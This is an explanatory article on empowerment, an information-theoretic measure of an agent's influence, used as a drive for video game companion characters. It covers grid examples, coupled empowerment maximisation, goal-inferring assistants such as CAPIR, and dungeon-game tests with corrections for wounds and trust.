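# Empowerment as a Drive for Video Game Characters and a Model of Players

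## What empowerment measures and why it was tried on game characters

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's next actions could change what it later perceives. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* as a general motive for living things and artificial agents when they have no particular task. Game researchers later applied it to non-player characters (NPCs), the video game characters that the program controls. They began with companions, NPCs meant to support the player, to find out whether a companion could behave sensibly in a game it hadn't been prepared for.

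### Characters written for one game

Most NPCs follow instructions that a designer wrote for one game. A state machine gives a character a handful of modes, such as patrolling or fleeing, with rules for each mode and for switching between them. A behaviour tree arranges checks and actions in branches, which the program runs through at every decision. Merrick (2008), in *Modeling Motivation for Adaptive Nonplayer Characters in Dynamic Computer Game Worlds*, reviewed the methods behind games such as *The Sims* and *Half-Life* and found that these characters can adapt only within rules set in advance. Learning only partly removes this limit. In reinforcement learning, a character improves by trial and error according to a numerical reward. The fighters in the Xbox game *Tao Feng* adapted their technique this way, but their reward covered only fighting, so they had no way to find a new skill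 worth learning.

The problem gets worse when the game itself keeps changing. In *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (2016), Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton had in mind sandbox games, where players can rebuild the world, and procedural content generation, where algorithms rather than people make levels, items or rules. A companion's rule for fetching the key to a locked door is useless in a generated level without keys, and a reward for collecting coins stops making sense once a new rule makes coins worthless.

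One answer is to give the character a motive in place of a goal. Merrick, at first with Maher, replaced the task-specific reward with a signal that the program computes from the character's own experience. "Interest" peaks for events that differ moderately from earlier ones, and "competence" peaks for tasks that the character has partly learned. Merrick tried both in a simulated village with a mine, a forge, a forest and a carpenter's lathe. Over 50,000 steps the motivated characters learned between 17 and 23 routines, while characters rewarded simply for repeating a randomly chosen task learned about five. Two characters with identical programs became a blacksmith and a carpenter. In a second experiment, monsters appeared halfway through and broke the forge and the lathe. The motivated characters then learned 7 to 12 further routines, such as killing a monster or running from it, and those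 with both motives adapted best. The village had only 52 states, and Merrick conceded that ordinary hand-written rewards would have worked there. Guckelsberger and colleagues pointed out that these characters also act alone and do nothing on the player's behalf, which is a drawback in a companion.

Language models are the more recent alternative. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) analysed 42 papers on characters that use them and found 15 systems in which the model only talks, 15 in which it both talks and issues actions, and 10 in which it mainly acts. Games are adopting the characters that talk. *Monster Fantasy Lets Players Tame and Ride Defeated Monsters* (Palumbo, 2026) described a role-playing game with more than 100 villagers who converse in real time. In the papers that reported timings for large cloud-hosted models, a response took between 2.6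 and 15 seconds, which is slow for a companion in a fight, though Mian and colleagues also list smaller and pre-computed systems that respond in under a second. Language models draw on extensive knowledge of what objects such as swords and doors are for, whereas empowerment uses no such knowledge.

### Actions, sensors and bits

The definition of empowerment divides a game into three parts. The agent's actions, written A, are the things it can do at a given moment. Its sensor, S, is the part of the game state it is defined to perceive, such as its own position and health. Everything else is the environment. An action changes the environment, the environment determines the next sensor reading, and the agent chooses its next action based on that reading.

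A simpler measure would count the available actions. Othello players use such a count, called mobility, as a rule of thumb, and prefer positions with more legal moves, other things being equal. But different actions may have the same outcome. *Empowerment*, the other 2005 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, gives the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. These count as one action for an agent that perceives only which page is open, but as two for an agent that also feels its hands. Empowerment therefore measures the variety of outcomes that the agent's sensors can distinguish.

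Information theory, the mathematics of communication, supplies the measuring. Suppose an observer knows how often an agent picks each of its actions, but does not know which one it has just picked. The observer's uncertainty about the next sensor reading S′ is the entropy H(S′), which is 1 bit for two equally likely readings and 2 bits for four. If the observer now learns the action, some uncertainty may remain because chance plays a part in the result. Call the remainder H(S′|A). The difference between the two is the mutual information:

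I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A)

This is the average number of bits that the reading carries about the action. It depends on the agent's habits, and an agent that always does the same thing scores zero. To remove the dependence, one takes the largest value that any set of habits could produce. Engineers call that maximum the channel capacity when the thing in question is a telephone line or a radio link. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv treated the agent's body and surroundings as a line of the same sort, with the action as the message sent and the later sensor reading as the message received:

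E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here p(a) stands for the probabilities with which the agent might pick its actions. The calculation starts from the current state of the game, so each state has its own value of E. In n-step empowerment, A is a sequence of n actions, S′ is the reading after the last one, and n is called the lookahead. Game research mostly uses sequences fixed in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a variant that lets later actions depend on what the agent observes along the way and counts the whole path as well as its end point. This variant's value is never lower than the simple form's.

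In a deterministic game, each action has only one possible result, so H(S′|A) is zero and empowerment is the maximum of H(S′). This entropy is greatest when all reachable readings are equally likely, so empowerment equals log2 of the number of distinguishable outcomes within reach.

### A character on a grid

Take a character on a square grid that can idle or move one cell north, south, east or west, with a sensor that reports its position. A move into a wall leaves it where it was, which is the same outcome as idling. In the open the five actions lead to five different cells, and one-step empowerment is log2 5, or 2.32 bits. Beside a wall one move duplicates idling, so four outcomes remain and the value is 2 bits. In a corner there are three outcomes and 1.58 bits. A longer lookahead keeps this order but widens the gaps:

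| Position in a large walled room | Cells reachable in 1 step | Empowerment, n = 1 | Cells reachable in 3 steps | Empowerment, n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from any wall | 5 | 2.32 bits | 25 | 4.64 bits |
| Against a wall | 4 | 2.00 bits | 16 | 4.00 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 10 | 3.32 bits |

*Predicting Player Experience without the Player* (Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues, 2017) uses the same room to show the effect of lookahead. With n = 1, only the cells along the walls differ from the rest of the floor, which is uniform. With n = 3, the values rise smoothly from the corners towards the middle.

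Klyubin and colleagues computed empowerment for a maze of ten by ten cells. One-step empowerment ranged from 1 bit in a dead end, where the character can only stay or go back, to a maximum of 2.32 bits. Ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, and cells with high values tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze. A calculation that looks only a few moves ahead therefore reflected something about the layout of the whole maze. This may not hold for other mazes, since the layout can change just beyond the steps the calculation covers.

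Randomness lowers empowerment even when the number of possible outcomes stays the same. A character in a dead end with one free cell next to it can stay or move, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. Suppose the floor is slippery, so that an attempt to move fails half the time. A character that reaches the next cell must have tried to move, but one still in the dead end may have chosen to stay or may have slipped. The character's influence is greatest if it tries to move 40 per cent of the time. It then reaches the next cell 20 per cent of the time, which makes H(S′) about 0.72 bits. The floor's randomness accounts for 0.40 of these, leaving 0.32 bits of empowerment, about two thirds less than before. If the floor moved the character regardless of what it did, empowerment would be zero, however many cells it might land in.

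### Potential influence and the motive built on it

None of these numbers depends on what the character does. A character that idles in the middle of the room for an hour keeps its 2.32 bits of one-step empowerment, because it could move at any time. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) compares the calculation to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains, which is the body and what it could do.

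The maximisation produces a set of probabilities, such as the 40 per cent above, which serve only to score the state and do not tell the character how to behave. Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search*, noted that the best-scoring mix may well include action sequences that end badly. To choose an action for an empowerment-maximising character, the program works out the state that would follow each available action, computes the empowerment of that state, and picks the action with the highest result. With n = 1, a character in a corner moves along a wall (2 bits) and then away from it (2.32 bits), after which no move can raise the value. With n = 3, it keeps moving until three free cells separate it from every wall.

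The empowerment maximisation hypothesis is that an agent without a more specific goal should seek states of higher empowerment, or, as its proponents put it, "everything else being equal, keep your options open". They argued that death gives sparse feedback and populations are too small for natural selection to teach an animal the right response to every situation, so a signal that is useful across situations would be valuable. They also thought that many of the things animals and people strive for give them more options. High status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money lets a person do more things. If all actions of a dead agent have the same effect, its empowerment is zero, so an agent that seeks empowerment would avoid death without a separate rule about danger.

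In the survey chapter *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) listed successes that included balancing a pole on a moving cart, but said that the work so far was not conclusive for the empowerment hypothesis, either as biology or as a way to design artificial agents. They also noted that an empowerment maximiser will not go to a desired state if it offers few options, such as an exit at the end of a narrow corridor. This may be less of a problem in games than elsewhere. Salge and colleagues argued in 2018 that progress in a game usually brings the player more empowerment, while granting that a win condition can conflict with it. Their argument rests on how designers tend to build games, and it is plausible for a game that gives the player new abilities but less so for a puzzle.

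Empowerment appeals as a drive for companions partly because it differs from curiosity. A curious agent looks for something new to learn and loses interest in a place it understands. An agent driven by empowerment, once it knows how its actions work, prefers the place that offers the most options, which can be a familiar one. The 2013 survey therefore treats the two drives as complements. Interest and competence also depend on one character's learning history, whereas empowerment depends on a state, a set of actions and a sensor. The program can therefore compute empowerment as easily for the player as for the NPC, which allowed Guckelsberger and colleagues to build a companion that weighs the player's empowerment along with its own.

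### What the calculation leaves out and what it requires

The formula does not refer to keys, enemies or treasure. Klyubin and colleagues illustrated the effect of this with a single box on an open grid and a lookahead of five steps. Without the box, the character can reach 61 cells from anywhere, which gives an empowerment of 5.93 bits. A box that cannot be moved blocks some paths, so empowerment falls slightly near it, to 5.86 bits at the lowest. A box that the character can push raises empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits nearby, because each combination of the character's position and the box's position counts as a separate outcome. An empowerment maximiser would therefore avoid the fixed box and approach the movable one, although its program does not describe boxes as obstacles or tools. If a designer changed whether the box could be pushed, the character's behaviour would change too.

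The result holds only if the character perceives the box. If the sensor leaves out the box's position, a pushable box makes no difference, and empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. So even a designer who writes no goals influences the character's goals by choosing its sensor. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes the sensor as selecting the components of the future state that the agent seeks to control. A character whose sensor covers only position will seek room to move, and adding health or ammunition to the sensor changes what it pursues. "Task-independent" is therefore a fair description of the formula, but somewhat less accurate for the finished character.

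The sensor and the lookahead also have to suit each other. If the lookahead is too short, the pushable box is out of range and the character has no reason to approach it. If the lookahead is too long, the differences between cells disappear. Given 100 steps in the ten-by-ten maze, the character can get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores log2 100, or 6.64 bits. An overly rich sensor has the same effect. If it records every past action, every action sequence counts as a different outcome and all states score the same. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", since an agent that can do and perceive everything has no grounds for preferring one place to another.

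Calculating empowerment requires a forward model, which predicts the sensor readings that would follow from given actions. An agent can build one by trying actions at random and recording the results. In a game, the program already contains the rules and can run them ahead, which is a major reason games suit the method. However, the number of action sequences grows as 5ⁿ on the grid, so trying them all soon becomes burdensome. The model must also be accurate, because a character that calculates with outdated rules will head for options that no longer exist.

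The calculation also has to account for everyone else who acts. On the empty grid only the character moves, but in the turn-based game that Guckelsberger and colleagues used for their companion, the player acts between the companion's move and its next sensor reading. Whatever the companion cannot predict about the player acts as noise, as the slippery floor did, so even the companion's own empowerment depends on an assumption about what the player will do.

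## Setting up a character that takes the player into account

A companion that maximises only its own empowerment treats the player as just a source of noise and an obstacle. Its calculation doesn't include whether the player is winning, stuck or about to die.

Suppose four corridors meet at a crossing, and two characters can't occupy the same cell. The player stands in one of the corridors, a dead end one cell deep, and the companion stands on the crossing. The companion can stay or enter any of the other three corridors, so its one-step empowerment is log2 4, or 2 bits. Inside a corridor it could only stay, go on or go back, so its empowerment there would be 1.58 bits. It therefore stays on the crossing, so the player can never leave the dead end.

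Guckelsberger and colleagues described such a character as "strictly egocentric". In their dungeon game, it would stay in the middle of the room and wouldn't follow the player through a corridor into the next one. They cited a player in an earlier study who disliked a companion for putting her own escape ahead of helping. They wanted a companion to keep the player able to play, to support the player's goals without hindering them, and to preserve itself so it could go on helping.

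### The rule and its rationale

In coupled empowerment maximisation (CEM), a companion considers the player's empowerment when choosing an action. *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues, 2016) sketched the idea for people and machines that make art or music together. In the two-agent version, a machine scores each action by α times its partner's empowerment plus (1 − α) times its own. The paper predicted, for instance, that a marimba-playing robot could support a pianist by playing a tune that leaves the pianist many possible responses, but the researchers did not build such a robot.

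The version for game companions, from the same year, has a third term:

score(a) = αC · E[companion] + αT · E[transfer] + αP · E[player]

The companion takes the action a with the highest score. The three α's are weights that the designer sets. Each E[…] is an expected value, the average empowerment over the states the action could lead to, weighted by how likely they are.

The middle term uses transfer empowerment, which is the influence that the companion's actions can have on what the player later perceives. The formula is the same as for ordinary empowerment, except that the actions belong to one character and the sensor to the other:

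transfer = max over p(a) of I(A of the companion; S′ of the player)

This term is meant to keep the companion where it can do something for the player, even if there is nothing to do at the moment. Guckelsberger and colleagues call this "operational proximity". It often means standing nearby, but a companion that can unlock doors from a terminal might be most useful there. Influence of any kind raises the term's score, so a position from which the companion could shoot the player also scores well. The player term has to ensure that the companion uses its influence to help.

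The case for the player term is that more options help players whatever their goals are. A player can reach a treasure or an exit only if some sequence of actions leads there, and empowerment grows with the number of distinguishable outcomes that action sequences can produce. The companion therefore doesn't need to know which outcome the player wants. Guckelsberger and colleagues argued that the player's goals guide the companion indirectly, because they determine where the player goes, and the companion computes the player's options from there. This guidance is fairly weak, since the calculation uses the player's present position but not where the player is heading.

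The argument also requires that progress towards a goal gives the player more options and influence. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, expected sensible behaviour in any game that meets this condition, such as building units in strategy games, collecting items in role-playing games and finding stronger weapons in shooters. In all these examples the player accumulates things. The condition is harder to meet where a player has to spend resources or commit to a single route to win.

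Later work formalized the rationale. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) considers an assistant that increases a person's influence over future states. It proves that, with a long enough horizon, this influence gives a lower bound on the square of the person's average reward. The influence is measured for the person's actual behaviour, whereas ordinary empowerment uses the best possible mix of actions. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, and that the person can eventually reach every state. A dungeon game doesn't fit the first assumption, because nearly every player wants to reach the exit. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* drops that assumption and proves a less encouraging result, that a person can't be good at attaining many different goals without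 empowerment, but can have plenty of empowerment and attain none of them. The two results are compatible because little influence is wasted if every state matters to some possible goal, whereas a person with a few particular goals may gain influence over things that are irrelevant to all of them.

Researchers have also applied the idea outside games. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a language-model assistant trained to increase programmers' influence over future outcomes without knowing what they intend. Programmers in a user study preferred it to a baseline assistant.

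### What each character perceives

Before a program can apply the rule, a designer has to decide what each character perceives. In the 2016 dungeon game, each character's sensor covered its own position, direction and health, as well as the identity and relative position of any other character within two units. The player's sensor also covered whether the game was running, lost or won. This doesn't give the companion a reason to prefer victory, because empowerment treats a win as just another distinguishable sensor reading, worth no more than a loss.

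No character could sense another character's health or direction. Guckelsberger and colleagues considered this separation crucial because it keeps the different kinds of empowerment from overlapping. If the companion's sensor included the player's health, the companion could produce two different readings by wounding the player or leaving the player alone, and its own empowerment would rise whenever it had that choice. The companion's own empowerment term would then reward power over the player, which the transfer term already does, and the designer could no longer adjust the two separately. With separate sensors, the companion protects the player only if the player's empowerment has a positive weight.

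### Whose turn it is

The characters in the dungeon take turns, first the player, then the companion, then the enemies. Suppose the player has just acted at move 0 and the companion must choose an action for move 1. The enemies will act at move 2, the player at move 3 and the companion again at move 4.

For each action the companion could take, the program works out the possible states at move 3, after the enemies have reacted, and computes the player's empowerment there. It then considers how the player might act and computes the companion's own empowerment and the transfer empowerment at move 4. This measures each character's options when that character can next use them. Each calculation looks ahead a further n of the character's own actions. In the 2018 game, which had only a player and one NPC, the two evaluations came one and two moves after the decision.

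The program can predict exactly what the enemies will do, because they always chase or shoot at the nearest character that isn't an enemy. It can't predict the player as precisely, so Guckelsberger and colleagues had it treat all of the player's possible actions as equally likely.

This assumption needs no data and no knowledge of the player's goal, which suits a companion meant for unfamiliar games. It is also plainly false. If a player has walked east for ten turns, the program still assigns the same probability to a step west as to another step east. The NPC in the 2018 game treated the player as equally likely to walk into lava or stay on safe ground. Such a companion also treats its own ally as just as likely to shoot it as to do anything else, and the dungeon experiments showed that this needed correcting. Guckelsberger and colleagues later suggested modelling the player as an empowerment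 maximiser too, at least in games where progress brings more options.

When every action is equally probable, some outcomes can still be more probable than others. If a player in a dead end can idle or try to move in four directions, four of the five actions leave the player in the same place. The program therefore assigns an 80 per cent probability to the player staying there, although a person would most likely walk out.

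### Lookahead and weights

The companion in the 2016 game used a lookahead of two (n = 2). The lookahead limits the distance at which the transfer term has any effect. Suppose that the player stands still and sees two steps away, and that the companion can influence the player only by being seen. A companion more than five steps away can't enter the player's view within its next move and the two after it. Its transfer term is then zero for every action it could take and gives it no reason to come back. An ability that works at a distance, such as shooting, would extend the range.

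The weights were 0.5 for the player, 0.3 for transfer and 0.2 for the companion itself. The order reflects the companion's duties, with the player's survival above its own, but the exact numbers came from trial and error. Guckelsberger and colleagues used the same values in all their scenarios and warned that they might not suit another game. They suggested that a companion could instead maximise the player's empowerment first, then transfer, then its own empowerment, which would need no weights. Alternatively, an evolutionary search could adjust the weights while a general game-playing program played through the game many times. A negative weight on the player's empowerment produces an opponent instead of a companion.

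A term's influence on a decision depends on its weight and on how many bits its empowerment varies by from state to state. That variation depends on what each character can do and perceive, so a weight of 0.5 doesn't give the player half of the influence over each decision. If a designer gives the companion several new abilities, its own empowerment may vary more and so affect the decision more, even though its weight is still 0.2.

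### A companion in a corridor

In this example, a corridor one cell wide is closed at one end and opens into a large room at the other. The player stands at the closed end, and the companion stands in the next cell, which is the only way out. Each can idle or move one cell in any of four directions, and the lookahead is one step. To keep the arithmetic short, each character senses only its own position when its own empowerment is calculated, the player sees the companion if it is within two steps, and the player stays still while the companion decides.

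If the companion stays, the player can't go anywhere and has an empowerment of 0 bits. The companion can remain there or step into the room, which gives it 1 bit. The player would see the difference between these two outcomes, so transfer empowerment is also 1 bit:

0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.50

If the companion steps into the room, the player can stay or advance, which is worth 1 bit. The companion can now reach five cells, for 2.32 bits. The player would see it in two of these cells, the one where it stands and the one back in the corridor. The other three are out of view, so they all look the same to the player. This makes three distinguishable readings and a transfer empowerment of 1.58 bits:

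0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.3 × 1.58 = 1.44

The companion therefore clears the way. The same calculation shows what happens if it goes on into the room while the player stays at the closed end:

| Companion's position | Player | Companion | Transfer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the exit | 0 bits | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits | 0.50 |
| First cell of the room | 1.00 bits | 2.32 bits | 1.58 bits | 1.44 |
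| One cell further in | 1.00 bits | 2.32 bits | 1.00 bits | 1.26 |
| Two cells further in | 1.00 bits | 2.32 bits | 0 bits | 0.96 |

The last three positions differ only in the transfer term, which makes the companion wait at the mouth of the corridor. When the player steps forward, the companion is in the way again. Moving one cell deeper into the room now scores 1.73 and staying scores 1.50, so the companion retreats ahead of the player.

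Assuming that the player stays still makes little difference here. If the player instead picks an action at random after the companion steps into the room, the score changes from 1.44 to 1.45. One time in five, the player moves up next to the companion, which blocks one of the companion's moves but lets the player see more of what it does.

In the corridor, all three terms favour leaving, so even an egocentric companion would get out of the way. At the crossing described earlier, the terms conflict. Suppose the weights are the same and the player stays still. If the companion remains on the crossing, the terms are 0 for the player, 2 for the companion and 2 for transfer, and the score is 1.00. If it enters another corridor, the terms are 1, 1.58 and 1.58, and the score is 1.29. The coupled companion therefore moves, which lowers its own empowerment but lets the player out.

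This result depends on the layout. If the other corridors are also only one cell deep, entering one of them gives 1 bit for each term and a score of 1.00, the same as staying. If the player moves at random, the score for entering falls to 0.90, because the player might step onto the crossing and shut the companion in. The companion then stays where it is and keeps the player trapped, even though the player has the largest weight. A lookahead of two solves this problem. With the other character held still in each calculation, leaving scores 2.00 and staying scores 1.00, because leaving lets the player reach four cells instead of one. A designer therefore needs to consider the lookahead and the kinds of level the companion will act in when choosing the weights.

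### Companions that work out the player's goal

The more direct approach is to infer what the player wants and help with that. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) gives a general model of this problem. A person and an assistant take turns acting, and the assistant sees everything except the person's goal, which stays the same throughout an episode. In one example, a person walks through a building to a destination the assistant doesn't know, and the assistant saves them effort by opening the right doors.

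To use this model, a designer must specify a finite list of goals, the probability and rewards of each, how the person behaves when pursuing each one, and how actions change the world. Even with all this information, finding the best assistance is PSPACE-complete, so an efficient method for the general case is unlikely to exist. Fern and Tadepalli obtained a better result for a restricted case, where the person always accepts useful help and unwanted help does no damage. Their assistant offers the action that suits the largest share of the goals still consistent with the person's behaviour, weighted by their initial probabilities. The average number of wrong offers is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, which is three for eight equally likely goals. CEM has no comparable guarantee, and couldn't have one without some assumption about goals.

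In *CAPIR*, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2011) adapted the approach to games in which players change their minds. In their test game, the player controls a shepherd and the program controls a dog. Only the shepherd can shoot ghosts, and the ghosts run away, so the dog has to help surround them. The number of possible states grows quickly with the number of ghosts, from a million with one ghost in a 100-cell maze to about 10 billion with three. The designers therefore treated each ghost as a separate subtask, and the program computed the best joint plan for each one before play began.

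During play, the dog keeps a probability for each ghost that the shepherd might be hunting. At each step the program first allows for a change of mind. In one illustration, the player sticks with the current ghost 80 per cent of the time and switches 20 per cent of the time. The program then compares the player's latest move with the plans. It assumes that players usually choose moves that are valuable for their current subtask, but sometimes make mistakes. If two ghosts seemed equally likely and the move is three times as likely from someone hunting the first, the probability of the first rises to 75 per cent. The dog then chooses the action with the highest value averaged over the ghosts:

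a* = the action that maximises Σ B(i) · Q(i, a)

Here B(i) is the probability that the player is hunting ghost i, and Q(i, a) is the long-term value of action a for catching that ghost.

Twenty graduate students played five levels with this dog and again with a dog controlled by a human expert, without knowing which was which. In the first three levels, they rated the program's dog at least as good as the expert's more than half of the time. It did less well on the fourth level, where one path could have led to any of the three ghosts. The dog started by treating each ghost as equally likely to be the target, and needed several turns to work out which one the player was after. On the fifth level, players took 4.3 per cent longer on average with the program's dog than with the expert's. This is direct evidence that people found the companion useful. The 2016 study of CEM didn't offer such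 evidence, because Guckelsberger and colleagues judged their companion by watching it in a few scenarios.

A companion that infers the player's goal can also act to reduce its uncertainty about it. *POMCoP* (Macindoe, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2012) presents sidekicks that use their beliefs about the player's intentions when planning. Such a sidekick may choose an action because the player's response will reveal the goal, or because the action is reasonably useful for several goals. The second kind of choice resembles CEM, except that POMCoP looks for actions that suit several explicitly represented intentions, while CEM counts every distinguishable outcome.

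The approaches differ considerably in what a designer must provide:

| Approach | About the game | About the player's goals | About the player's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fern and Tadepalli | How actions change the state | A finite list, with probabilities and rewards | How the player acts under each goal |
| Nguyen and colleagues | How actions change the state in each subtask | The subtasks, their rewards and the chances of switching | Mostly good choices for the current subtask |
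| CEM | Rules to run ahead, actions, sensors, lookahead and weights | Nothing | All actions equally likely |

*Games that auto-create content, including non-player character behaviour*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research results service, describes CEM's advantage as needing to know very little about the game world. That is true of the game's goals, but CEM still needs an accurate forward model of the game. If a level generator replaced the ghosts with locked doors, CAPIR would need new subtasks, rewards and plans, while a CEM companion could simulate the new rules immediately. *A quantitative study of interactions between coupled empowerment maximising and general game playing agents*, an Aalto University master's thesis, also reports that adding a CEM character takes no training and few changes to the game, although supportive behaviour did not emerge in its tests.

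CEM would probably work badly in CAPIR's own game. Shooting a ghost gives the shepherd no new abilities and removes something the shepherd could have chased around the maze. Unless a designer changed the game so that killing ghosts created new options, a CEM dog would have little reason to help catch them.

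## Testing and correcting a companion in a dungeon game

Guckelsberger and colleagues tested their companion in a small dungeon crawler, a game in which the player works through a series of dangerous rooms. The player and the companion have to get past enemies to reach a goal. Each character has health points and can idle, shoot, or move one step in any of four directions. Shots have a limited range and travel in the direction the character is facing. The researchers chose this genre partly because it traditionally relies on generated levels and chance, which cause problems for scripted companions, and partly because turn-based play on a grid of tiles makes behaviour easier to compute and analyse.

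The researchers first gave the companion three duties (protecting the player, supporting the player and preserving itself), none of which refers to anything specific to the dungeon. They then designed four scenarios to test these duties and watched how the companion behaved. When it misbehaved, they changed the general rule rather than the scenario, and kept the change from then on.

Guckelsberger's doctoral thesis, *Intrinsic Motivation in Computational Creativity Applied to Videogames* (2020), calls this kind of work a qualitative, observational vignette study. Such a study can show that the rule can produce a behaviour, and why, but not how often the companion would help in levels that were not specially arranged, or whether a scripted companion would do better. In their 2018 paper on opponents, Guckelsberger and colleagues defended the method, arguing that numerical measures miss novelty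 and believability, and planned a quantitative study next. The later Aalto master's thesis was quantitative and found no supportive behaviour.

### Protecting the player

In the first scenario, an enemy is about to shoot the player, and the companion is facing the enemy. The companion shot the enemy whenever the weight on the player's empowerment was positive, whatever the other two weights were, and even when the enemy posed no threat to the companion.

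To see where this behaviour came from, Guckelsberger and colleagues placed the companion in each cell in turn, had it shoot, and computed the player's empowerment. A dead player has no empowerment, so the value was highest where the companion faced the enemy at close range, and also where it stood between the enemy and the player and took the bullet, though nobody had written a rule for shielding the player. The value was lower where the companion faced the player, because the calculation allowed for the companion shooting the player.

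However, the companion protected the player only if its lookahead was larger than the player's health. With a lookahead of two, it would defend a player with one health point left but ignore attacks on anyone healthier. This is because in most games a wound doesn't change what the player can do until the last health point is gone. A player with one point left runs and shoots as well as a player with four. If the lookahead is too short to reach the player's death, empowerment is the same whether or not the player is shot.

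A longer lookahead would close the gap, but the companion would have to consider many more action sequences. With six actions, there are 36 sequences of two actions but 7,776 sequences of five, the length needed for a player with four health points. Guckelsberger and colleagues also expected that a companion looking that far ahead might become overcautious.

### Making wounds count

They turned instead to biology, where a loss of health usually goes with a loss of ability. The underlying argument comes from *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?* (Guckelsberger and Salge, 2016), which treats zero empowerment as a kind of death, the point at which an agent can no longer recover by its own efforts. By this definition, a robot with a full battery is dead once someone has switched it off. An agent that keeps its empowerment above zero can still maintain itself. But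 it can only use empowerment to detect danger if its influence declines as it nears death, and in most games it doesn't.

The correction, health-performance consistency, puts this decline into the companion's calculation. Let γ be a character's current health divided by its maximum health:

γ = h / h_max

In the calculation, each action has its normal effect with probability γ. Otherwise the character ends up in a default state, which is the state that would have followed from idling. For an action a in state s, the corrected probabilities are:

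p′(s′ | s, a) = γ · p(s′ | s, a), for every state s′ other than the default

p′(default | s, a) = 1 − γ + γ · p(default | s, a)

At full health nothing changes. At zero health every action amounts to idling, so empowerment is zero.

A character in a dead end that can either idle or move to the next cell has 1 bit of empowerment at full health. At half health, γ is 0.5 and an attempt to move fails half the time, as on the slippery floor described earlier. Its empowerment then falls to log2 1.25, or about 0.32 bits.

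The loss is smaller in proportion where the character has more directions to try. These are the one-step values for a character with a maximum of four health points, counting only its position:

| Health | γ | Dead end: idle or one move | Open floor: idle or four moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.56 bits | 1.53 bits |
| 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.32 bits | 1.00 bits |
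| 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.14 bits | 0.50 bits |
| 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

With the correction, every wound lowers empowerment, even at a lookahead of one. Otherwise, the first four rows would be identical and only the last wound would lower it. When Guckelsberger and colleagues repeated the first scenario with the correction, the companion could tell clearly where to shoot, and it protected the player from injury as well as death.

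With the straight-line version of the correction, the first wound on open floor lowers the player's empowerment by 0.79 bits and the fatal one by only 0.50, so a companion using these figures would have more reason to prevent the first wound than the fatal one. A designer could change this by making ability fall slowly at first and steeply as health nears zero. Guckelsberger and colleagues noted in 2018 that the formula allows for such non-linear versions.

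### Following without getting in the way

The second scenario has two rooms joined by a narrow corridor, and the player walks from one room to the other. A companion that considered only its own empowerment would stay in the first room because it would have fewer options in the corridor.

Physical robots have had the same trouble. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) describes a robot that followed a person around a room while trying to maintain its own empowerment. It kept clear of walls and obstacles, but it also avoided a narrow passage between it and the person.

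In the dungeon, transfer empowerment solved the problem by making the companion follow the player into the corridor. Once the player had left, the companion could influence what the player perceived only by following, and this outweighed what it lost by entering the corridor. With the other settings at their defaults, the transfer weight had to be at least 0.3, which was also its default value. A longer corridor, or a companion that stood to lose more by entering it, might well have needed a different weight.

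The third scenario tested whether the companion could stay close without blocking the player. When the companion stood directly beside the player, each blocked one of the other's moves, so both had low empowerment. The terms for the player's and the companion's own empowerment would therefore have driven the characters apart, but the transfer term pulled the companion back. As a compromise, the companion stood diagonally next to the player, which left all four of the player's moves free. When the player walked on, the companion went ahead or followed behind.

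This scenario also exposed the second fault. The companion sometimes fled from the player because it assumed the player was as likely to shoot it as to do anything else.

Suppose the companion is at its full health of one point and has 2.32 bits of empowerment on open floor. The player has six actions, one of which is a fatal shot. If the companion stays in the line of fire, its expected empowerment is five sixths of 2.32, or 1.93 bits. If it steps aside, it keeps the full 2.32 bits. The companion therefore has a reason to stay out of the line of fire even if the player doesn't intend to shoot.

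Avoiding unpredictable agents is a general effect of empowerment, not one specific to the dungeon. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) had already presented empowerment as a motive for this avoidance. Salge and Polani simulated a robot that shuts down for safety when a person comes too close. The robot's empowerment dropped to zero inside the shutdown distance and was low around it. When the simulation predicted the person's movements more accurately, the dangerous area became smaller and more sharply defined, and the robot could keep more of its empowerment near the person if it stayed out of their path.

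Guckelsberger and colleagues didn't have a better prediction of the player, so they added an assumption of trust. The program leaves an action of the player out of the companion's expectations if all of the following hold:

- the companion's empowerment is above zero before the player acts;
- the action could lead to a state in which the companion's empowerment is zero;
- the probability of that state, given the action, is greater than a threshold τ.

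In the example, the rule excludes the fatal shot, the other five actions share the probability, and staying put is worth 2.32 bits again. The threshold keeps actions that are only slightly risky for the companion and might greatly benefit the player. The program compares the companion's empowerment immediately before and after the player's move, so that it doesn't attribute the effects of an enemy's actions to the player. With the rule, the companion remained within the player's shooting range more readily.

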